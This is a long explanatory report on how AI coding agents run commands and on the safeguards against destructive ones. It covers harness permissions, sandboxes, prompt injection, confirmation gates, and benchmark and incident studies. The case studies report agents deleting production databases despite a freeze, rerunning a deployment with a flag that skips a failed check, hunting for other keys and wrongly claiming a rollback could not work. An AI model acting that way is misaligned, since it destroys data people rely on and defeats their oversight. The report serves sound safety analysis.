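# Safeguards against destructive commands in AI coding agents, and the gap between default settings and regulated use

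## How coding agents run commands

An AI coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent runs tests, installs packages and calls cloud services until it judges the job done. Most of these commands are harmless, but some can erase a database or a folder of files, and agents have done this to live systems within seconds. Vendors now offer many safeguards, but some are off by default. Hospitals and banks also have duties that a lone programmer does not, so a tool with many safeguards may still not meet their needs.

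### From request to command

Suppose a developer types "fix the failing migration". A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a column to a table, and this one stops with an error. The model can't fix it by itself because it only produces text. According to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, Claude only names a command, and the application around it runs the command and returns the output. This application is called the harness, and it can also refuse the model's requests.

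The harness begins by assembling a prompt. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what goes into it for Codex: standing instructions, the current folder, the type of shell (the program that interprets typed commands), definitions of the available tools, and finally the developer's own words. The model then either writes a message to the developer or makes a tool call, which is one structured request to the harness. For the migration, the first tool call might look like this:

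```
tool:     shell
command:  npm run migrate
workdir:  /home/dana/booking-app
```

So far nothing has happened to the database. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, separate the model, which chooses a step, from the harness, which checks that step against policy, and the operating system or remote service, which carries it out. Depending on its settings, the harness may run the command, refuse it, ask the developer, or pass it to a second model for review. If the command runs, the operating system starts a process, the migration fails again, and an error such as "column already exists" comes back as text. The harness adds that text to the conversation and sends it all to the model, which chooses the next step.

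The loop repeats until the model answers without a tool call. In an example from Anthropic, a request to fix failing tests takes four passes. Claude runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports success. Bigger jobs take dozens of calls, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before handing control back. The developer may see little of this. In one of the Texas slides, a two-sentence request launches six processes.

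Refusing a command doesn't end the agent's loop. The harness returns a rejection message in place of the result, and Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed, according to Anthropic. Trying again helps if the new approach is safer, but it may not be. To make a database migration pass, for example, the agent can usually either correct the script or delete the whole database and rebuild it, which is routine on a practice copy with no real data. The harness receives either choice as a line of text in the same format.

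### Whose access the command uses

The harness normally runs under the developer's own account, so the commands it starts do too. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the consequence: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

An agent's commands can reach files outside the project folder, and a developer's home directory often holds login keys for servers and access keys for cloud accounts. Claude Code has a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on shell commands, but it is off by default. Anthropic warns in its guide to the feature that even with the sandbox on, commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, unless someone lists the files to protect.

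Environment variables are a less visible way for an agent to gain access. A program receives these named values when it starts and passes them to every program it starts, and developers commonly use them to store database addresses and passwords. *Using Bedrock with Claude Code?*, from the security vendor Imperva, describes how this can expose Amazon keys. Some customers reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and put their Amazon keys in Claude Code's settings to do so. Every shell command the agent runs may then receive those keys, and if they grant broad permissions, the agent has broad access to the company's Amazon account. Imperva has a commercial interest in the problem, but the mechanism is ordinary Unix behaviour. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* covers a setting that filters out variables with names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, and Claude Code has a switch that strips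 credentials from the processes it starts.

Cloud credentials matter most because they let a command affect systems beyond the machine it runs on. When a command sends a valid key to a cloud service, the service checks whether the key permits the request and, if so, carries it out. The request may not show that a model chose the command.

This is also where the difference between production and staging comes in. A production system is the live one, with real users and real data. A staging system is a close copy where a team rehearses changes first. The migration command can be identical for both, with a single environment variable, the database address, settling which one it changes. And that variable can slip. Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, and environment variables do not persist from one to the next, as Anthropic notes in its tool reference. An agent that sets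 the address to staging in one command and runs the migration in the following one may therefore fall back on whatever address it inherited. (Applications built on Anthropic's plain bash tool behave the opposite way: one shell stays open and the variable survives.)

The access-control vendor Formal argues in *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* that agents make it especially valuable to keep separate credentials for development, staging and production. The reasoning is sound, because if an agent can reach only the staging credential, a mistaken command can damage only staging.

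### Instructions and controls

Our developer would like to tell the agent to leave the production database alone. Where that sentence goes makes a large difference.

An instruction can go in the request or in a project file such as CLAUDE.md, a text file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of each session. (Several other agents use AGENTS.md.) Either way, it is added to the text the model reads. Anthropic calls such files "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance, especially with vague or conflicting instructions. If two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. It may also follow instructions less reliably when the file is longer than about 200 lines.

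Instructions can also weaken over a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so the harness eventually replaces the older conversation with a summary, which may omit detailed early instructions. Claude Code re-reads the main CLAUDE.md from disk after summarizing, so that file is a safer place for a lasting rule than the opening request. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes the same problem in the design of OpenDev, an open-source agent that counters it by inserting reminders at the moment of decision. These reminders are also text, so they work only if the model follows them.

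A control works differently, because something other than the model decides what happens. There are three places to put one:

- The harness can apply a permission rule, which allows, questions or refuses tool calls that match a pattern. Claude Code enforces these rules itself, and Anthropic is explicit that nothing written in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md changes what they allow.
- The operating system can confine the running process in a sandbox. The University of Vermont, in guidance on Claude Code, describes this boundary as one that the system kernel holds regardless of what the command does.
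- The remote service can refuse. If the developer's database account has no right to delete tables, the database rejects the attempt, whichever program sent it.

Instructions to a coding agent are easy to mistake for enforced controls. Anthropic's documentation includes sample text for an organisation-wide CLAUDE.md file with the line "Never push directly to main", which means not publishing changes straight to the shared copy of the code. Just below, a table lists enforced settings, not CLAUDE.md, as the way for administrators to block a command. A company that copied only the sample would make such a push less likely but would not block it.

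Instructions are still worth writing because no pattern can cover every harmful command, and a model that has been told the limits wastes less effort on commands that will be blocked. According to Bolin, the Codex harness sends the model a description of its sandbox and of when to ask for permission, while the sandbox operates separately. In Bui's agent, prompt text is the first of five safety layers, and later layers include approval checks and user-written blocking scripts.

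### Prompt injection

The strongest reason not to rely on instructions alone is that someone other than the developer may also give them. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in a downloaded package. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the aim as tricking Claude into running dangerous commands.

Prompt injection can work because the agent loop feeds command output back to the model. In Bolin's example, Codex displays a project's README file, and the contents become part of the model's next input. If a stranger had added a line telling coding agents to send the developer's keys to some address, the model would have received that line with the rest of the file. Codex does label parts of the prompt by role, with the system's and developer's messages ranking above the user's, but the model itself still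 has to apply that ranking. Anthropic acknowledges that giving Claude broad access to code and files creates risks, "especially in the case of prompt injection".

A model may follow an injected instruction, but that doesn't expand the permissions of the database account the agent uses. The agent can still use every permission the account already has, so inherited access and prompt injection are more dangerous together than either is alone.

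### With and without a person present

In an interactive run, a developer is at the terminal, so the harness can pause for approval before running a command. Claude Code's permission prompt shows the exact command with a short description and offers choices such as approving it once, approving similar commands from then on, or refusing. The developer can also press a key to cancel a running command, but this won't undo a deletion that a remote database has already carried out.

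In an unattended run, a script starts the agent, perhaps every night or each time a colleague submits code for automatic testing, and nobody is there to approve commands. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's non-interactive mode denies any request that still needs a person's approval, then continues the run. Whoever sets up the job therefore has to decide beforehand how to handle approvals. They can list the permitted commands, let an automated reviewer judge each action, or turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic advises turning off the prompts only in isolated environments where the agent cannot cause damage.

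Unattended runs also lose the check on whether the user trusts a folder. A project can contain hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points. Claude Code's non-interactive mode shows no trust dialog, so by default it runs a project's hooks even in a folder the user has never trusted. The `--bare` flag skips the hooks.

Interactive and unattended runs overlap in practice. If a user starts an interactive session and then leaves, the agent is running unattended, and its settings determine whether it stops before the next risky command.

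### A hospital developer

The same developer might instead maintain a hospital's appointment-booking software. This is a regulated setting, meaning that law or a binding standard governs who may see the data, how systems change and what records the organisation keeps. The developer's shell holds a credential for the patient database, which the developer uses to investigate faults. The request is still "fix the failing migration", and the inherited address happens to be that of the production database.

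Even a command that only reads data can send patient details outside the hospital. To diagnose the error, the agent may query a few rows of the patient table, and the output goes back to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. Some providers offer zero data retention, under which they still receive the details but do not store prompts and outputs after answering.

A narrower credential would have helped prevent the agent from deleting and rebuilding the table. If the agent does so anyway, the developer can reverse its edits to the migration script within moments, because Claude Code copies each file before editing it, but it doesn't copy databases or other remote systems. If the hospital restores last night's backup, the allergies and prescriptions recorded today will be missing, and staff must find them elsewhere while treating patients.

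Regulated use can also require a different kind of approval. When a programmer working alone presses "Yes", the person with the most to lose has agreed to the command. A hospital may require a second, authorised person to review any change to a production system before it is made. A click in the developer's own terminal doesn't meet that requirement, because it shows at most that the person who asked for the work also allowed one command.

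After a destructive command, someone has to establish what happened, perhaps months later and for an outside inspector. The database logs the command under the developer's account because the agent used that account. From that entry alone, an investigator can't tell whether the developer typed the command, approved it at a prompt or never saw it. Claude Code saves each session, including its tool calls and results, as a plain text file in the developer's home directory, but the developer can edit or delete that file.

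## What makes a command destructive, and how agents come to run one

While fixing the hospital's migration, the agent could delete the appointments table, send patient rows to an outside server, or write booking code that lets one patient read another's record. All three would be serious, but only deleting the table is destructive in the sense used here.

### Three tests

A destructive command removes or overwrites something of value that nobody can restore cheaply and completely. Judging one takes three questions:

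- What state does it change? State means whatever persists after the command ends, such as files, database rows, saved versions of code and running servers.
- Can anyone restore the old state, and at what cost in time and missing data?
- Did the user authorise this particular change?

A destructive command is still destructive when the user has authorised it. A company that retires a product may tell an agent to permanently delete the product's database, and the agent does its job by deleting it. In the accidents below, the agent made a change that was hard to undo and that the user hadn't asked for.

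Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give a formal definition of a neighbouring idea, the overeager action:

```
Overeager(op)  ≡  op ∉ A  ∧  ( ΔΣ_write ≠ ∅  ∨  ΔΣ_read ∩ R ≠ ∅ )
```

Here A is the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action op outside that set is overeager if it changes anything in the environment Σ, or if it reads anything on a list R of sensitive places, such as stored keys. The formula does not account for whether a change can be undone, so it covers both adding an unwanted line to a settings file and deleting the only copy of a password. Rates of overeager action therefore include actions that are not destructive.

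Leaking data differs from destroying it because the owner keeps the original but loses control of a copy, and a backup doesn't help with that. Insecure code does no harm until someone puts it into use, so a reviewer has a chance to find the flaw, whereas a deletion takes effect as soon as the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of test tasks called SABER that also counts destroyed files and data separately from leaked information.

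### Hard cases

Git, the version-control system most programmers use, records a project as a series of saved versions called commits. The command `git reset --hard` returns the project's files to a chosen commit. If the developer has committed all their work, they can still recover it, because Git normally keeps abandoned commits for weeks. But Git doesn't store uncommitted edits, so the reset may overwrite the only copy. An agent may run the command just to get back to a clean starting point.

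A force-push replaces a branch (one line of a project's history) on the shared server with the sender's version. Programmers routinely do this to branches that only they use. On a shared branch it can remove colleagues' commits, which can be restored only if someone still has a copy on a laptop and notices the loss in time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions, lists force-pushing over history among the irreversible losses to block by default. It also illustrates unclear authorisation with a user who says "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, or set of changes awaiting review. The user has not mentioned a force-push, but an agent may use one. In their catalogue of 55 agent actions, Qu and colleagues handle such cases by making the scope of some actions depend on their arguments, so that an agent may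 push to a feature branch but not to the main branch.

The database command `DROP TABLE appointments` deletes a table and all its rows. In staging, a script can usually rebuild the table in minutes, so the command is barely destructive there, although a tester may lose data that took days to prepare. In production, recovery depends on backups. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad, a customer of the cloud host Railway, asked for help after a similar command removed a whole group of tables. Someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made backups or switched them on.

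Terraform builds cloud infrastructure from a written description and records what it has built in a state file. `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists. This is the normal way to clean up a practice environment and stop paying for it. If the folder contains a different state file, the same command can delete the infrastructure a live business runs on.

Wu and colleagues give a clear example. `make` is a tool that runs recipes from a project file called a Makefile, and by convention `make clean` deletes only files that the tool can rebuild. A user asks an agent to remove such files and recompile, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project the recipe deletes the `build/` folder, as expected, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and the local version history. The request and the command are the same in both projects, but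 the user authorised only the harmless result.

A reader can't apply the three tests from the text of these commands alone. The results also depend on what is in the folder, which database the address points to, or what a file elsewhere contains, and the agent often hasn't checked.

### Four causes

Anthropic distinguishes four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by deleting something it judges to be in the way. An agent can also make an honest mistake about an action's blast radius, meaning how much damage it can do and how many people's systems it can affect. For example, it may take a shared resource for a test copy. The other two causes are prompt injection and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice at the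 time, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

The company keeps an internal log of incidents, and the examples it has published start from everyday work:

- A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete. The user may have meant only the local ones.
- A user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared group of computers, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. It could have been someone else's.
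- A deployment failed a preliminary check, so the agent ran it again with a flag that skips the check.
- An agent met a login error and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other keys.
- An agent wanted to share a script for debugging and composed a command to post it on GitHub Gist, an outside service.

Posting the script would be a leak. Searching for keys destroys nothing by itself, although it can precede a deletion. The log also records an agent that attempted migrations against a production database, much like the hospital example.

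Overeagerness and honest mistakes are hard to separate in these cases. Anthropic classes the branch deletion as overeager, even though it attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted instruction. Both descriptions fit because the agent misread the request and then took an irreversible step without asking. The distinction matters mainly for prevention. Clear names and labels can correct an agent's mistake about which database is live, but they do less when the agent has correctly identified the live database and deletes from it anyway. Anthropic points out that blocking the action works whatever the cause.

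Some losses come from simple mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes a case in which Claude Code tried to delete three project folders with `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The last item, `~/`, is the user's whole home directory. The following summer, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that an agent had mistaken a home directory for a temporary backup. Another developer lost 700 gigabytes because of a clash between variables while testing safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

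### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app on Replit, a service that hosts programs and has an agent that writes them. He had declared a "code and action freeze" to keep the production system unchanged. According to posts quoted in Fortune (2025), the agent ran commands anyway and deleted the database. Qu and colleagues put the loss at more than 1,200 records.

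The trigger is uncertain. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked at empty query results, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The agent could reach the database because Replit hosts it along with the app. The missing control was a freeze enforced by something other than the model. Lemkin had also told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but evidently nothing stopped the commands when the agent did not comply.

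The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried it anyway and got his data back, according to the blogger Vanlightly. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's own posts.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club is an online community that teaches data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline of the loss as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. On the evening of 26 February he was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate. He added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The accident then took four steps:

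1. Grigorev had a new computer, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one. Without any record of the existing infrastructure, Terraform began to create all of it again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, cancelled the run and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. Claude unpacked it, and the old state file, which listed the live course platform, replaced the current one.
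4. Claude announced that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the duplicates through Amazon's command-line tool. Grigorev found this logical and let it run.

By about 11 p.m. the database, its network and the load balancers were gone, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Claude had used Grigorev's own Amazon access, which covered production. Terraform normally waits for a typed "yes" before destroying anything, but his timeline mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that prompt. He also hadn't switched on deletion protection, a provider setting that blocks deletion requests.

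The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of Amazon support, whose staff found a snapshot that his console did not show. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion, including 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

This account comes only from Grigorev, and Fortune (2026) gives the same one, but he has little reason to invent a story in which he is at fault. He had seen the destroy command and not objected, because he thought it applied only to the duplicates, so a prompt showing him the same command again would probably not have saved the database. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he emphasized limiting what an agent can access more than trying to block every dangerous command.

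### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with one request to its host, Railway. The founder, Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway's Abdelwahab gives another in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

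The two agree that the agent found a Railway token (a key that authorizes commands to the host) in a file on the user's machine. It then sent a `volumeDelete` request, which erases a storage volume, the disk space that holds a database. Railway's interface carried out the request without requiring confirmation.

Only Crane's account describes what led up to the deletion. He writes that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume. The token it used was in a file unrelated to the task, and he says the deletion took nine seconds. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule in its prompt against running destructive commands without a request. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026)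 found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, so it is unclear why Cursor let the request through.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane says he created it only to add and remove web domains, that nothing warned him it could do more, and that every Railway token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that this token had access to the whole account, but that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, such as staging. He concedes that the setup page did not make the choice obvious. Both may be right, because Crane wanted to limit which operations the token could perform, while Railway's narrower tokens limit where it works. A token for managing production domains would have needed access to production, so even a narrower one might still have permitted the deletion. The token could do far more than its job required,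 and no safeguard required a second decision before the data was deleted.

They also differ on recovery, mostly because they wrote at different times. Crane posted on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion. He wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and that Railway could not say whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars that day, and staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

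On Monday 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. By 30 April both sides said the data was back, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Some coverage is therefore out of date, and some is imprecise. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage, but in Crane's post 30 hours is the time since the deletion.

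PocketOS could not have counted on the rescue. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee told another customer that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour grace period then applied only to deletions on the website. Railway extended it to the programming interface after the PocketOS case.

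### 48,000 files, September 2026

A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is the only source for the story, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared.

The agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-option prices, and most of the work went well. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the failure happened when the agent rebuilt a testing environment. The test folder contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder elsewhere on the disk appear in a second place. A safe cleanup removes the junction and leaves the folder it points to, but the agent's cleanup treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found.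 *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, on the French site Developpez.com, traces the fault to a cleanup script that the agent had written itself, so the harm, as with `make clean`, came from what the command called.

The agent needed only the developer's ordinary permission to delete files. Nothing confined the script to the test folder, and there was apparently no copy of the project on another machine. The deletion also damaged the local Git repository beyond recovery, so the version history was lost too. In the three earlier cases, a copy survived somewhere the command did not reach, twice without the customer knowing about it, but no report mentions a surviving copy in this case.

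### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Four well-known losses in fourteen months could mean that such accidents are rare, or that few people publicise them. Incident reports aren't enough to calculate a rate, because they don't include the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong.

Even the count of accidents is unreliable. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, while a developer who loses a folder and restores it from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. One event can also look like several, as when the deleted Reddit post about the 48,000 files led to at least four articles, including a second one in TechRadar, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Incident databases can also preserve early versions of a story. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary,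 records "significant data loss", although it is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery.

### How often agents overstep in tests

Researchers can measure how often agents take destructive actions by giving them many tasks and checking each result. Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times in total, using four coding programs and six models. Each request is harmless and can be completed within bounds, but every scenario contains at least one trap. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and one is an old settings file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four programs deleted the settings file.

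Runs are classified as overeager or not by applying fixed rules to logs of the agent's actions and snapshots of the files. The table gives the share of overeager runs for the three models that ran in all four programs.

| Program | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
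| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to the harness, because OpenHands asks before continuing and the other three are more permissive by default. OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks, at 74.8% against 69.9% for Claude Code, so its restraint did not come from doing less work. (Its figures leave out runs that timed out.)

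Telling the agent its limits also helped. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on a smaller set of 76 scenarios, with and without a paragraph stating what the user had consented to. Without the paragraph, the overeager rate rose from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6 and from zero to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they also varied other features of the scenarios, so the benefit in ordinary use may be modest.

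These rates come from scenarios with traps in them, and by the definition above they include snooping and unwanted edits. They may also be somewhat too high, since people who re-examined 50 runs agreed with about three quarters of the rules' verdicts that a run was overeager. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario. A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), was designed to provoke the behaviour and found it in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs.

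In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle vague instructions. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 maintenance requests, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a server, for a total of 2,208. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or reach shared or production systems. Five combinations of program and model ran every version with approval prompts off.

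Depending on the combination, agents hit the wrong target or went too far in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, because it excludes runs in which the agent asked a question, stopped, or otherwise left the task undone.

Agents did the most damage when the target was vague. When the request named one exact object, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. When the request used a phrase like "the old one" that fit several objects, this fell to 8.6%. The stakes had almost no effect on how often agents acted, which was 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would spread. That is worrying for production work, where developers might hope that the word "production" is enough to make an agent careful.

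Two of the three models in this study, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small and cheap, and vendors have since released stronger ones. Ji and colleagues also deliberately made the requests vague, and they warn against reading their figures as a forecast for companies that keep a person in the loop.

### How often it happens in real sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions, dating from September 2024 to April 2026, from 1,639 public code repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. A second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, which left 16,118 episodes.

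In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse, or about one for every 1,900 sessions. In most of those 11, the agent crossed a limit the developer had set. In one example, an agent rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work, and in another, an agent finalised a release without confirmation.

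This is far below the benchmark figures, but the studies measure different things. The benchmarks count every overstep, in tasks designed to prompt one, with nobody there to intervene. Tang and colleagues' 11 cases are only the severe oversteps, from ordinary work in which a developer was often watching.

The figure of 11 is uncertain. The model's severity ratings matched those of human experts in only 64% of a test sample, and a few wrong labels would raise or lower the total substantially. The sessions come from people who chose to publish their logs, which leaves out private company projects. An episode also counts only if the developer complained in the chat. One of the two logging tools saves its records inside the project folder, so an agent that deleted the folder could also have deleted the record of doing so.

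Harm to systems outside the project made up 7.82% of damage cases when developers worked from the command line, where they tend to delegate larger jobs, compared with 1.60% in code editors. In 91.49% of problems with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself only after the developer objected. It corrected itself unprompted in 2.99%.

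## Asking a person to confirm

The most familiar safeguard against a destructive command is a confirmation gate, which holds an action until a person approves it. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found these gates in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026.

### What happens at the gate

Most harnesses let an agent read without asking for approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, listing a folder or searching a file doesn't trigger a prompt, but most other shell commands do. Claude Code also prompts the user when it can't fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, similarly needs approval to edit files, open web addresses or run shell commands that could change the system. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex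 combines a sandbox with an approval policy that sets when the agent must stop and ask for approval.

Claude Code's confirmation prompt can offer more than a yes or a no. When Claude wants to run a project's tests with `npm test`, for example, the developer can also turn off further prompts for commands that start with `npm test`, or switch to a mode in which a model reviews commands instead. Refusing ends the agent's turn unless the developer adds a note, which the model receives as the reason for the refusal and then continues working.

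"Don't ask again" has the longest-lasting effect. For a shell command, Claude Code saves the answer as a permission rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to every later session in that repository. Suppose our developer accepts it for `npm run migrate` while working on staging. A month later, the inherited database address is the production one, and the same command runs without a prompt. Approvals for file edits last only until the session ends. Anthropic says Claude Code omits "Don't ask again" when the prompt can't show everything the option would allow.

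Other tools set the scope of an approval differently. If a user of Copilot CLI approves `rm ./this-file.txt` for the rest of the session, the agent may then run any `rm` command, including GitHub's example of `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes almost everything in the current folder. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* explains that the code editor VS Code lets the user choose separately how much to approve (the exact command, commands with the same beginning, or all commands) and for how long (this session or this project).

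### Stronger forms of approval

A click takes the same effort whether the command runs a test or deletes a table. Some services therefore make people type the name of a resource before deleting it. Someone who has to type `bookings-production` may notice that it isn't the staging copy. Terraform's typed "yes" lacks this benefit because the word is the same for every target. An agent can type the name itself if the question appears in its own shell, so the question has to reach the person outside that shell. Whether typed names work better than clicks for agents' commands is largely untested.

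The developer can also be asked to approve a plan. The agent describes the whole job in ordinary language and waits for approval before starting, so the developer can object to the approach as well as to single commands. But the agent writes the plan before it has met any obstacles. At PocketOS, a plan approved at the start would probably not have mentioned deleting a volume.

Approval by a second person separates the one who wants the change from the one who permits it. A version that the agent can't get around works like this:

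1. The agent prepares the command but has no credential that works in production.
2. A separate system stores the exact command, its target and the reason for it, and notifies an authorised colleague.
3. The colleague approves or rejects it under their own login. The system won't accept an approval from the person who made the request.
4. The system runs that command, and no other, with its own credential, and records both names.

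Many teams already do something close to this for code. The agent submits the migration script as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and a deployment system runs it. The colleague sees the request fresh, though a busy one may approve it as quickly as the developer would have. The procedure also takes time, and the agent can bypass it by using the developer's own login if that login still works in production.

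*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half said they require extra human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% said they rely on another developer to check agent-written code. The person who made the request may therefore do much of the extra review, which would not satisfy rules that require a separate approver.

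### Four premises

An ordinary prompt is meant to let a person stop a command that shouldn't run. This works only if the prompt appears, the person reads it, the text shows what the command will do, and the person can judge whether that is acceptable. If any of these conditions fails, the command runs anyway, and the record may show that someone approved it.

### When no prompt appears

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users have either turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure sounds worse than it is because it includes users who only stopped the prompts for a command like `npm test`.

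Rules that users write also remove prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands, and the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because an interpreter runs whatever code the agent gives it. The announcement is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules.

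Vendors sometimes encourage people to work without approval prompts. Copilot CLI has an autopilot mode for unattended work, and its opening menu recommends "Enable all permissions". GitHub explains that with limited permissions, the agent automatically denies any action that needs approval and may not finish the task. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. If the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

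*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Like other incident reports, these can't be used to calculate how often such failures happen.

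### When nobody reads it

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's comparison with plans is better evidence of carelessness. Users reject 39% of plans, so they evidently do push back when Claude shows them something they want to think about. But rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure attention alone.

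Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was always no. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text was different. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. (Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.)

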